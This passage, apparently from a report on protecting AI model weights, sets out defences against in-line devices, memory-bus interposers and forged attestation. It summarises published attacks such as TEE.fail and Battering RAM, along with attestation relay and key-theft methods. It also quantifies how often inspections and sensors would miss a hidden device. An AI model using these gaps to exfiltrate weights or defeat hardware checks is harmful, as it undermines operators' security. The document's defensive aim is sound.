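The standards body behind PCIe has issued a correction, which manufacturers can also apply to equipment built to the older 5.x versions. When CERT published its notice, it listed Intel and AMD as affected and four companies, including NVIDIA, as unaffected. NVIDIA may have been listed as unaffected because a bounce buffer doesn't depend on PCIe's own encryption. CERT listed the status of the other 19 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, as unknown. Software may not detect an error caused by one of these flaws, so operators need to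 ask their suppliers whether their firmware includes the correction.

### Interposers on the memory bus

Server processors encrypt main memory, but they do so less thoroughly than MACsec encrypts a cable. MACsec's packet numbers make two identical frames look different once encrypted. Memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers has no such number. In simplified form, it is

$$C = E_K(a,\ P)$$

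where $P$ is the data, $a$ is its address in memory, $K$ is the key and $C$ is the encrypted result. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the result is the same both times. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and, for data with few possible values, work out what they are.

Chip makers chose this method to protect more memory. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of their own attack, explains that Intel's earlier design for personal computers was stronger but covered at most 512 megabytes. The server design covers up to a terabyte. A simple scheme that added an eight-byte counter to each 64-byte block would use about 125 gigabytes of that terabyte, and the processor would have to read and update the counters as it worked.

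Even the stronger design leaked information, because Intel encrypted the contents of memory but not the addresses. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched which addresses a protected program used and obtained confidential data from a spelling checker and a database program. According to *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), the data included English words that users had looked up. Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, which made such attacks seem impractical for most people.

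Three studies in autumn 2025 demonstrated much cheaper attacks on Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| Study | Platforms | Stated cost | Access required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | No more than $1,000 | Direct access to the hardware | Extracted keys, including attestation keys |
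| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Read and altered SGX-protected memory; defeated SEV-SNP protection |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Access to the hardware and control of the operating system's core | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

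*WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports the WireTap attack, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, says the hardware for WireTap and a second attack, Battering RAM, costs between $50 and $1,000. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the Battering RAM study, gives a figure for that attack close to $50. According to SecurityWeek, some of the Battering RAM researchers had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with equipment costing $10. Intel and AMD fixed that problem in software, but Battering RAM got around the fixes.

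TEE.fail, by the WireTap group, is the most relevant attack for current clusters because it works on DDR5, the memory in recent servers. It is also harder to carry out. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls the machine. A cleaner with a few minutes beside an open server couldn't do it alone, but an administrator might.

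The hardware in WireTap and TEE.fail only observed signals, so on a network cable it would count as a passive tap. Encryption normally defeats a passive tap, but it failed here because the encrypted data repeated. Battering RAM's interposer was a true in-line device because it changed signals on the bus, making the processor access the wrong memory locations.

None of the three studies copied a large AI model, and the memory bus would be a poor place to try. Intel describes WireTap's method as one for data with few possible values. The encryption works on 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight two-byte weights, and eight weights can have so many combinations of values that an observer would rarely see the same combination twice. An attacker would get more from the small secrets that control access to the weights, such as the attestation keys that the studies extracted.

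#### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of their products. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against changed or replayed data. It doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel extends the same position to DDR5. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan to provide a fix.

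This position is a reasonable description of what the companies sell, but it is awkward for customers who rely on confidential computing because they don't trust whoever runs the data centre. An AI developer with its own guarded hall is better protected, but it is still exposed to maintenance staff and government interception, both of which KU Leuven names as possible ways to get the access.

Some newer Intel processors can also check whether someone has altered the contents of memory, which Intel recommends as a defence against attacks like Battering RAM. This check doesn't prevent an interposer from reading repeated values. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that no update to existing processors can change the memory encryption itself, and they expect memory interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

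A lasting fix would have to change the hardware. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes giving each memory module a certificate from its manufacturer or another trusted party and a private key that never leaves the chip. Whenever the server starts or someone replaces a module, the processor checks the certificate and agrees on a new key with the module. Both then use this key to authenticate the data that passes between them, so an interposer without it couldn't change or replay the data undetected. Secrecy would still depend on the memory encryption, so the design would protect better against Battering RAM than against WireTap.

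### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip of its identity and the firmware it has started, which a remote party then checks. It lets an operator verify a server before giving it anything secret. Details differ between manufacturers, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret that the chip keeps inside it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. This secret, together with a small piece of code that nobody can change, forms the root of trust.
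2. When the chip starts, the fixed code calculates a fingerprint of the next piece of firmware before running it. That firmware does the same for the piece after it, and so on.
3. The remote party, or verifier, sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the random number and the fingerprint of everything it has started.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the random number. It also checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the certificate and that the fingerprint is on an approved list.
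6. If everything matches, the verifier sends the secret, such as the key that decrypts the model weights.

The second and fourth steps amount to

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1},\ c_i), \qquad R = \mathrm{Sign}_k(n,\ m)$$

where $H$ is a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint and $c_i$ is the code of stage $i$. The final fingerprint is $m$, the random number is $n$, the chip's private signing key is $k$ and the report is $R$. Changing any stage of the firmware changes $m$. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

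The report also describes how the chip is set up, and the verifier should check that too. For example, NVIDIA's H100 has a developer mode for confidential computing, and its report shows when that mode is on. A verifier that checked only the signature could send weights to an accelerator set up for debugging.

### Three claims that attestation can seem to make

A successful check can leave an operator believing three separate things:

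- the chip is genuine;
- it runs approved firmware;
- nothing else sits on the path between the chip and the verifier.

Attestation gives good evidence for the first two, as long as the signing key is still secret. It gives none for the third.

Suppose an operator has a key server that gives a weight-decryption key to any machine that passes attestation, and someone has put an in-line device on the network cable of a genuine GPU server. The key server sends a random number, which the device forwards to the GPU server. The GPU server signs an accurate report, which the device forwards back. Every check succeeds because the chip is genuine and its firmware is approved. If the key server then opens an ordinary connection to the same network address and sends the decryption key, the device can answer the connection and keep the key.

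802.1X has the same weakness, and repeating the check doesn't help in either case. Timing the replies is also unlikely to help, because signing a report normally takes far longer than a signal takes to cross the building.

An ordinary attestation report identifies a chip but not its location, so the device could forward the random number to a genuine accelerator in another city, and the report would look equally good.

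#### Binding the session key to the chip

The remedy is to make the chip sign the key that will protect the rest of the conversation. For each session, the chip creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one and puts the public one, $p$, in the report:

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_k(n,\ m,\ p)$$

The key server encrypts the weight key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. In the thought experiment, the in-line device can still forward the report, but it can't decrypt the key server's reply. If it replaces $p$ with its own public key, the signature no longer matches and the key server rejects the report.

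As with MACsec, the device can still delay or drop messages, but the operator no longer has to assume that the path is empty.

The protection also ends where the session key is used. If software on the processor decrypts the weights and passes them to an accelerator, the PCIe connection needs its own encryption, and the memory bus remains a weak point. Ideally, the accelerator would create the key itself, so that the weights stay encrypted until they reach it.

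### When someone steals an attestation key

All of this fails if an attacker has the chip's private signing key $k$. The attacker can then sign a report on any computer and claim to be a genuine chip. The report can include any approved fingerprint, whatever software the computer is running. Binding also fails, because the attacker can put their own $p$ in the report, and the key server will encrypt the secret to them.

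In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed how to forge Intel attestation reports. Intel's system depends on an Intel-signed program that holds a certification key for the machine and uses it to certify the keys that sign reports. The researchers extracted the certification key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for either SGX or TDX without running any of the protections that the reports described.

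They also carried out the relay from the thought experiment on real products, passing NVIDIA's attestation with a report from an accelerator in a different computer. The software they tested used a processor report and an accelerator report together to show that a job was protected. The researchers forged the processor report, took the accelerator report from the other computer, and ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook without a TEE. The accelerator report was genuine, but the customer relied on the processor to confirm that the accelerator that produced it was running the job.

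A third result shows the risk of giving many servers the same key. Secret, a blockchain service, shared one master key among all the machines that ran it. The researchers extracted a private key from the protected program on a single machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. An AI cluster in which every inference server receives the same weight-decryption key would have the same weakness. Separate keys for each server, or for each part of the model, would limit what one compromised server could decrypt.

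Guarding the hall doesn't fully prevent key theft, because someone could extract a key before the server arrives or while it is away for repair. The stolen key would keep working until the manufacturer revoked it or the operator stopped accepting it, and neither would have a reason to do so unless they discovered the theft.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access to steal an attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware let them run their own code on its security processor, and weak access controls then let them read the secret. AMD makes the attestation key depend on the firmware version so that an updated chip can prove it has the update, but someone with the secret can calculate the key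 for any version, including one the chip isn't running. Milan is several years old, and the result doesn't mean that newer AMD processors have the same flaws. But it does show that a valid report doesn't rule out a stolen key, even if nobody has opened the server.

### Accelerators that authenticate one another

These results help explain why the SL5 draft standard requires accelerators to authenticate one another without trusting the server around them. If the processor controls which accelerators may join a job, an attacker who defeats the processor can add a fake one. Under this rule, the server would only carry messages between the accelerators. Each accelerator would send the other a random number and a new public key, and each would sign all four values. They could then calculate a session key that stays secret from the server and any in-line device.

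For this to work, each accelerator needs its own root of trust, with an identity built into the hardware and secure key storage. Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator to run only code that the operator has approved and signed. They ask for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during calculation.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that has been cited as promising, does not require operators to trust the host processor. It attests both the accelerator's firmware and the sequence of tasks the accelerator runs. The sequence matters because an attacker might send data out by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Operators could instead approve only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole. They could do this without waiting for new chips, but it would take more work on their own software.

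Others in the field regard this kind of hardware as a priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank areas of AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth.

### Limiting exchange to approved peers

Mutual authentication still leaves a gap, because a genuine accelerator may not belong to the operator. Someone could buy the same model, load the approved firmware and connect it to the cluster. That accelerator would pass any check that accepted every genuine chip from the manufacturer.

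An approved-peer rule closes this gap. The operator signs a list of the public keys of its accelerators, and each accelerator exchanges data only with chips on that list. The list needs little storage, since 32-byte fingerprints for 4,096 accelerators take up about 131 kilobytes.

Keeping the list up to date is harder. Accelerators fail often in large training runs, and each replacement requires a new list that every other accelerator will accept. The operator could instead sign a separate certificate for each accelerator, which would avoid updating the list everywhere, but it would then need a reliable way to revoke the certificates of removed accelerators. With either method, whoever controls the operator's signing key can admit a hostile accelerator, so signing a new list or certificate should require approval from more than one person.

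Chuang and colleagues recommend a version of this for processors. Customers would keep a list of specific chips they knew to be in secure locations, and send secrets only to those. Several blockchain services began introducing such lists after TEE.fail. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the certificates of the machines they control, so that customers can tell which machines have physical protection.

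A looser approach is to verify the location without naming individual chips. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), for instance, deals with verifying that a protected virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. This is easier for customers who rent whatever server is available. For a developer that owns its accelerators, a list of specific chips is stricter and probably no harder to maintain than the inventory it should already have.

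Researchers who study export controls have proposed a related mechanism, often called a fixed set. The manufacturer would limit each accelerator's high-speed connections to a chosen group of other accelerators, so that a buyer couldn't combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A fixed set resembles an approved-peer list, but it is meant to restrain the owner, so the manufacturer or a government would control membership. A developer worried about intruders needs to control the list of approved peers.

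Approved lists also reduce the damage from stolen attestation keys. Without a list, an attacker might be able to impersonate a server using a key from any chip of the right type, anywhere in the world. A list limits the attacker to keys from chips the operator has approved. If the same identity then appears in two places at once, the operator has a clear sign that something is wrong.

A list of approved keys can't reveal an interposer inside an approved server, because the server's chips are genuine, their firmware is approved and their keys are on the list. Finding the interposer depends on tamper sensors or on somebody opening the case.

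## Physical control of rooms, cables and deliveries

Somebody has to bring an in-line device into the building, either by carrying it or by hiding it inside equipment that the operator ordered. Guards, doors and inspections can make this much harder. They work best at the entrance to a hall and on the few cables that leave it. A large cluster has far too many cables and components for anyone to examine them all closely.

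### Four routes into the hall

| Route | What makes it possible | Main control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Contractors lay cables before the doors and alarms work | A guarded site, and a full inspection before any weights arrive | Hardware that looks like part of the design |
| Delivery | Equipment passes through factories, warehouses and lorries | Vetted suppliers, seals, and tests on arrival | One altered unit among thousands |
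| Maintenance | Technicians replace cables and modules every day | Escorts, and spare parts from the operator's own store | An altered part that is already in the store |
| Staff | Employees have permission to be there | Vetting and a two-person rule | Two people working together |

Security is often weakest during construction. The Security Industry Association (2025), a US trade body, lists common failures when builders reuse specifications from other industries or older data centres. Some perimeter systems still don't work when the data centre goes live, so the owner relies on temporary measures. Some operators discover only after the warranty has expired that parts of their security system are missing or wrongly installed. Builders have also mounted cameras 18 feet up, which is too high for the facial recognition they were meant to do.

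A device that a contractor hides at this stage can end up in the operator's first inventory, and later checks would then treat it as normal. The operator should therefore compare the cabling with the design drawings after the contractors leave and before the first model weights arrive.

Technicians will handle cables during maintenance for as long as the cluster runs. If each of 300,000 cables needed attention once in ten years, technicians would work on about 82 a day. Many of those jobs would involve replacing an optical module, and an escort can't tell a good module from an altered one by watching someone plug it in. The operator can reduce this risk by issuing every module from a locked store, recording its serial number, and forbidding technicians to bring their own.

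### Rooms

The room rules in the SL5 draft standard build on ICD 705, the US directive for facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues call an area a Red Zone if systems there can store, process or reach protected information. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, although it may be in the same building. The whole weight enclave is in a Red Zone, as is any office where researchers connect to the wider protected network.

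The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, even where ducts and power cables pass through. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. The shorter limit seems to suit servers that run all night with model weights in memory better.

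An outside technician who comes to replace a switch would enter like this:

1. The technician goes through the outer door of a small vestibule.
2. The inner door stays locked until the outer one closes. The technician must provide more than one proof of identity, and sensors check that nobody has followed.
3. An employee with the highest clearance in the draft escorts the technician throughout the visit, and staff log everything the technician does.
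4. The technician leaves through the same kind of vestibule.

Even employees with that clearance can't work in a Red Zone alone, because the draft requires two authorised people to be present. A repair by an outside technician could therefore occupy two cleared employees. If the 82 daily cable jobs took half an hour each, they would take 82 hours of cleared staff time, or about ten full shifts.

The two-person rule stops an insider from acting alone, as long as the second person pays attention and understands the work. It fails if an adversary recruits both. The NIST guidance quoted in the draft suggests rotating approval duties for sensitive commands to reduce the risk of collusion, and operators could rotate pairs of technicians for the same reason. The draft also calls for interviews with candidates for the highest clearance and their referees, and new checks every 13 months. Thiergart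 and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can investigate people only to a limited extent, and that developers may need government help.

Interlocking doors control who enters but don't reveal what people are carrying. An optical module fits in a pocket, so the operator would also need to search people and their tools.

Another weakness is that the company accredits its own rooms. The draft gives this job to the chief security officer or site security manager, who has a conflict of interest if their managers are eager to start a training run. It lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

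### Cables between rooms

The SL5 draft requires a protected distribution system for traffic from a weight enclave that leaves the Red Zone. This system encloses the cable in a conduit or another carrier that is hard to open without leaving marks or setting off an alarm. The detailed rules come from *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015) by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for US government systems that handle classified information. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), a copy of a US defence checklist, still refers to these rules.

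CNSS puts more emphasis on detecting an intrusion than on preventing it. Where the surrounding area gives too little protection for a simple pipe, it allows five types of carrier:

- A hardened carrier is steel pipe or ducting with permanently sealed joints. It normally stands at least 2.5 centimetres from walls and ceilings so that inspectors can see every side.
- A buried carrier lies at least a metre down, usually with about 20 centimetres of concrete around it in a medium-threat area.
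- A suspended carrier crosses between buildings at least five metres above the ground, with lighting at night.
- An alarmed carrier has sensors that detect any attempt to get into it. They alert an office with staff on duty day and night, and guards must respond within 15 minutes.
- A continuously viewed carrier is under observation at all times.

Alarmed carriers suit many data-centre cables. According to STIG Viewer, they can protect cables above suspended ceilings, below raised floors or inside walls, where inspectors can't see them. CNSS requires staff to test the alarm daily if the cable carries top-secret data. For most visible carriers, it requires up to four visual inspections a day, at random times. Up to four times a year, inspectors also open the access boxes, verify the serial numbers on locks and seals, and compare the route with drawings or photographs.

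CNSS wrote these rules for unencrypted traffic, and it prefers encryption for connections between sites. Thiergart and colleagues require physical protection even when the traffic is encrypted. They don't explain why, but their doubts about encryptors on long-distance connections may be the reason.

Alarmed conduit is worth using alongside encryption. It still gives some protection if the encryption fails, and makes it harder to install an in-line device that delays or drops encrypted traffic.

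CNSS doesn't recommend protected distribution systems, such as steel conduit, where the threat is high or critical. It rates threat by location, so a campus in a friendly country might qualify as low-threat. But the SL5 draft is meant to stop leading states, and steel conduit is unlikely to delay one for long. It is useful as a second layer but can't replace encryption.

These carriers are also practical only over short distances. CNSS requires a buried carrier to stay on land that the government or the responsible contractor owns or leases, so an operator could use one between buildings on a campus but not across a city. The draft's rule applies only outside the Red Zone. Technicians need regular access to the hundreds of thousands of cables inside, and sealing those cables in steel would make ordinary repairs almost impossible.

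### Deliveries

Supplier checks are meant to prevent altered equipment from reaching the loading dock. The SL5 draft calls for an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical their products are, continuous assessment of each supplier, and contracts that pass security requirements down to subcontractors. It also recommends lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme might supply some components, but private companies can use it only if they work for the government.

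Even a good supplier can't fully protect equipment after it leaves the factory. The NSA's interceptions worked without the manufacturer's cooperation. Nevo therefore proposes that the US government track AI components from manufacturing to deployment and map their shipping routes and handling to identify where someone could tamper with them.

Seals can help by providing tamper evidence. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from tamper resistance, which slows an attacker down, and tamper detection, which uses sensors to register an attack as it happens. A seal only works if somebody trustworthy examines it on arrival and compares its serial number with a record that travelled separately. The paper also describes the NSA's tampering as virtually impossible for a recipient to detect, so an intact seal doesn't prove that nobody opened the box.

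In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues recommend that the operator test a sample of delivered accelerators before accepting the shipment. The tests should confirm that the server can't read protected accelerator memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. For critical hardware, they also recommend X-ray examination, electrical testing and materials analysis before first use and periodically afterwards.

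Inspectors might find an extra chip by comparing a unit's X-ray with that of a trusted unit. Electrical tests might reveal an altered connection or an unusual power draw. Both methods depend on a reliable reference, and if someone altered the design at the factory, the reference unit might contain the same change. Material analysis often damages the part, so operators can use it only on units they are willing to lose.

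Sampling works well if many units are bad. If a fraction $f$ of a large shipment is altered, and tests always recognise an altered unit, then testing $n$ units chosen at random finds at least one with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If an adversary has altered 1% of 100,000 accelerators, testing 300 chosen at random would find at least one altered accelerator about 95% of the time. If only one has been altered, the same test would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and the operator would have to test 95,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

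A successful sample test is good evidence that the product works as designed and that nobody has altered a large share of the shipment, but it is very weak evidence about a single targeted unit. Operators can reduce the risk of missing such a unit with quick checks on every one, such as weighing it, photographing the circuit board and comparing its serial number with the manufacturer's records. They can then reserve slower tests for units with broken seals, unexplained delays or other warning signs.

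### How many cables can inspectors check?

Cables inside the hall present a similar problem, except that people keep working on them. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators with one back-end fabric port each. In a common design with three tiers of switches and full capacity between them, each tier adds about as many links as there are accelerators. That makes roughly 300,000 cables:

$$100{,}000 + 100{,}000 + 100{,}000 = 300{,}000.$$

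If somebody has hidden one in-line device and inspectors check a random 5% of the cables, they have a 5% chance of choosing the right one. If they repeat this independently 20 times, the probability of finding it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If inspectors make 300,000 cable checks in independent rounds, they do enough work to inspect every cable once, but they check some cables several times and miss others entirely. They can cover the whole cluster with the same amount of work by dividing the cables into 20 random groups and checking each group once.

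The table compares these methods for a device that stays on one cable. The last column assumes that an inspector who looks at the right cable recognises the device half the time.

| Method | Cable checks | Chance of finding it if every check works | Chance if half the checks work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random round of 5% | 15,000 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Twenty independent rounds of 5% | 300,000 | 64% | 40% |
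| Twenty rounds without repeats | 300,000 | 100% | 50% |

A full inspection is better for finding hardware that has been in place since construction. It is less reliable if people can add or move devices while it is under way, so an operator should combine it with random repeat checks.

Even a simple sweep would take two people working together 20,000 person-hours, or about 11 person-years, at two minutes per cable. Two minutes would be enough to look for extra boxes and check serial numbers, but not to open an optical module. Cables can have a separate module at each end, so the cluster could have as many as 600,000 modules to check.

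False alarms add to the work. If inspectors wrongly flagged one cable in 1,000, a full sweep would produce 300 false alarms for a single real device. A team that had investigated the first 200 and found nothing might well become careless.

Random checks are more likely to catch an attacker who needs several devices. Recording every part of a model as it loads onto 16 accelerators, for example, might require 16 devices. A random 5% check would find at least one of them about 56% of the time, because $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$. The same check would have only a 5% chance of finding a single device meant to capture a password.

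Inspectors can do better by starting with the most valuable or suspicious links. With eight accelerators per server, the cluster has 12,500 servers. If each has two storage connections, there are 25,000 storage links, a twelfth of the number of back-end cables. These links are valuable because they carry complete checkpoints. Any link that dropped without a matching maintenance order is also worth checking.

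To choose a sensible inspection schedule, an operator needs to know how often inspectors recognise a device in front of them. Nevo proposes quarterly government exercises that would include physical intrusion and tests with insider credentials. An operator could add a simpler exercise by hiding harmless dummy devices and counting how many the inspectors find. If they found 45 out of 60, the operator could estimate a detection rate of about 75%, though real devices might be harder to recognise.

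### Sensors on cables and inside servers

Sensors can monitor hardware between inspections. Most compare a current measurement with a baseline recorded when the operator believed the equipment was untouched. These sensors can miss a device that was already in place at that time, because the baseline includes it.

#### Reflections and signal loss

A time-domain reflectometer sends a pulse along a cable and listens for echoes. Connectors, breaks and the far end all reflect some of the pulse. The distance to each is

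$$d = \frac{vt}{2},$$

where $v$ is the speed of the signal and $t$ is the time before the echo returns. Light in a fibre travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond, so the end of a 50-metre fibre produces an echo after about 500 nanoseconds. If someone inserts a device 20 metres along, the fibre now ends there and the echo returns after 200 nanoseconds. The same method works on copper, with a different signal speed.

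Signal loss is simpler to monitor. Many optical modules can report how much light they send and receive. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light adds a loss of about 0.46 decibels:

$$10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.46.$$

A dirty or badly seated connector can cause a change of that size, so ordinary faults would often trigger a sensitive alarm. Measuring loss is also better for detecting a passive tap than an in-line device, because an in-line device sends its own light to the receiver. Reflections are better evidence of an in-line device because it changes where the cable ends.

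Where equipment and expertise are available, CNSS recommends recording reflectometer readings and signal levels as soon as installers finish a protected cable, then comparing them with new readings at each technical inspection. It doesn't specify how large a change should cause concern, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

CNSS had a limited number of protected cables in mind, not the inside of a training cluster. An operator with 300,000 fibres could use optical switches to connect each reflectometer to many fibres in turn. If each reflectometer served 1,000 fibres and took ten seconds per measurement, the operator would need 300 reflectometers and would measure each fibre about once every three hours. The equipment would have to work without interrupting the training traffic, and every optical switch would be another component to inspect.

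#### Radio waves inside a server

Sensors can also detect changes inside a server case, where an interposer might sit. Commercial options range from a switch that detects an open lid to a mesh of fine conductors around the protected circuit. According to Staat and colleagues, simple switches don't protect well enough against sophisticated attackers, while meshes are expensive and can't be resealed once opened. Meshes are therefore poorly suited to servers that need regular repairs.

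Staat and colleagues tested an alternative that uses radio waves. Two antennas inside a metal case measure how signals bounce around it. Opening the lid, moving a cable or adding a chip changes those reflections. The researchers measured 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and calculated the change at each one as

$$d = 1 - \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2},$$

where $a$ is the current signal strength and $b$ is the strength in the baseline. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the strength has doubled. The system averages the results for all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

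Staat and colleagues tested the system by having a robot push metal needles through holes in the lid, to imitate an attacker trying to reach a circuit. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. They reported that, over ten days in a running server, it reliably detected a 1-millimetre needle at a depth of 40 millimetres.

The running server was a harder test because the fans and changes in temperature also affected the signal. The researchers switched the processor between idle and full load every few hours and found that the readings followed the same pattern. They therefore collected 300 normal readings before the attacks began and ignored the 30% of frequencies that varied most. This helped considerably, but readings with and without a needle still sometimes overlapped slightly, and when they did, the system couldn't detect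 the needle.

The antennas also didn't cover the whole server well. The researchers limited the ten-day test to 117 of the 170 holes where the robot could insert a needle, all in the region with good coverage. They expected poor detection close to the case walls, including on the underside of the main circuit board. More antennas could help in some places, but protecting the underside might require a different server design.

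This is promising evidence from one server, but it doesn't show that the method would work across a cluster. A ten-day test with no false alarms would still be compatible with a rate of about one every three days. Across 12,500 servers, that rate would mean nearly 4,000 false alarms a day. The true rate could be far lower, but measuring it would take a much longer test on many more machines. False alarms would also be disruptive, because the system is meant to delete secret data when it detects tampering.

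The equipment could be cheap, since Staat and colleagues also got satisfactory results, with some loss of accuracy, from radio chips that cost less than $5 each. In later work, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) identified three remaining problems: attackers may manipulate the signals, environmental noise makes the readings less reliable, and regulations restrict the use of such a wide frequency range. They added a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves, and found that it made the system more sensitive and robust.

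The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones, so an operator would need an exception to use this kind of sensor there. An exception might be reasonable for a weak signal inside a closed metal case, but the operator would have to check that the sensor couldn't send data to anyone outside.

A battery-powered version might also protect a server during delivery if the manufacturer recorded the baseline at the factory. Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as possible tampering, which would suit a sealed shipment. But bumps and temperature changes in transit could cause many more false alarms than occur in a rack.

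### Monitors for an international agreement

If countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want evidence that the others were complying, so a government might one day let foreign inspectors install hardware in its AI clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to provide this evidence. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to check that the chips stayed in the building. They could add a secure processor beside each accelerator to save snapshots of the accelerator's memory or control which other chips it could communicate with. They could also limit the connections between groups of accelerators, for example by allowing fast traffic among 128 chips but little to or from the rest of the cluster.

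Some of this equipment would meet the definition of an in-line device. A unit that enforced a traffic limit would have to sit on the link and hold back frames, and a secure processor might do the same. The treaty would authorise the equipment, but the company's security team might still see it as a foreign device with access to the weights. Cameras aren't in-line devices, but the SL5 draft bans both cameras and wireless equipment from Red Zones. Lisa Thiergart is an author of both documents, so a lack of consultation between two groups doesn't fully explain the conflict.

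The host would want to open every monitor to check for hidden functions, but the inspectors would worry that a host who could open a monitor could also make it report false results. Scher and Thiergart describe one design in which an enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This would protect the inspectors' evidence, but a false alarm could destroy one of the host's accelerators.

Random sampling could help the host detect hidden functions in the inspectors' monitors. Suppose the inspectors brought 1,100 monitors of the same model, and the host took apart 100 chosen at random before the inspectors installed the rest. If 50 of the 1,100 contained a hidden function that the host could recognise, the host would almost certainly find at least one. If only one did, the chance of finding it would be about 9%. The host would face the same problem with its own deliveries.

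Cameras would be easier to reconcile with the room rules. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, they are mainly meant to ensure that declared chips don't leave, so inspectors could put them at the exits, in a Black Zone. There the cameras would record crates and people but not the equipment inside the hall. Inspectors could still enter occasionally with escorts to count the accelerators. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready yet.

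If an agreement required monitors inside the servers, the two countries would need to design them together and let each side test the same units. The host should record every monitor in its inventory and route the monitor's reports through a connection that it can inspect and limit. It should also protect the monitors from third parties, because a sealed box that the host's staff have promised not to open would be an attractive place for a third country to hide a device.

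## Limiting what a hidden device can take out

Inspections and sensors can easily miss one in-line device among hundreds of thousands of cables, so an operator also needs a plan for a device that gets through. Encryption leaves such a device with little worth reading. The operator can also limit how fast the device sends out any data it does collect, so that copying a model takes long enough for somebody to notice the theft or for the model to become out of date. This works because model weights are large, so it does very little to protect passwords and encryption keys, which are small.

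### How long a model takes to leave

The time needed to send a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ the bits per weight and $r$ the speed in bits per second. Training often uses two bytes per weight, but many finished models run on one. A trillion weights at one byte each make $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, or one terabyte.

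| What the thief needs | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight (2 TB) | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 51 years |
| One byte per weight (1 TB) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 25 years |
| Half a byte per weight (500 GB) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 13 years |
| A tenth of the one-byte copy (100 GB) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 2.5 years |

These are minimum times, because they assume that the thief can use the whole connection and never has to resend data. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office speed, the thief could copy the model overnight. At 10 megabits per second, defenders would have nine days to notice the theft, and the intruder at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory went unnoticed for about ten months. At 10 kilobits per second, the thief would finish long after the model had lost its value.

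### The outbound bandwidth cap

An outbound bandwidth cap is a hardware limit on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The operator doesn't have to know whether the attacker hid a device on a cable or found a flaw in the software.

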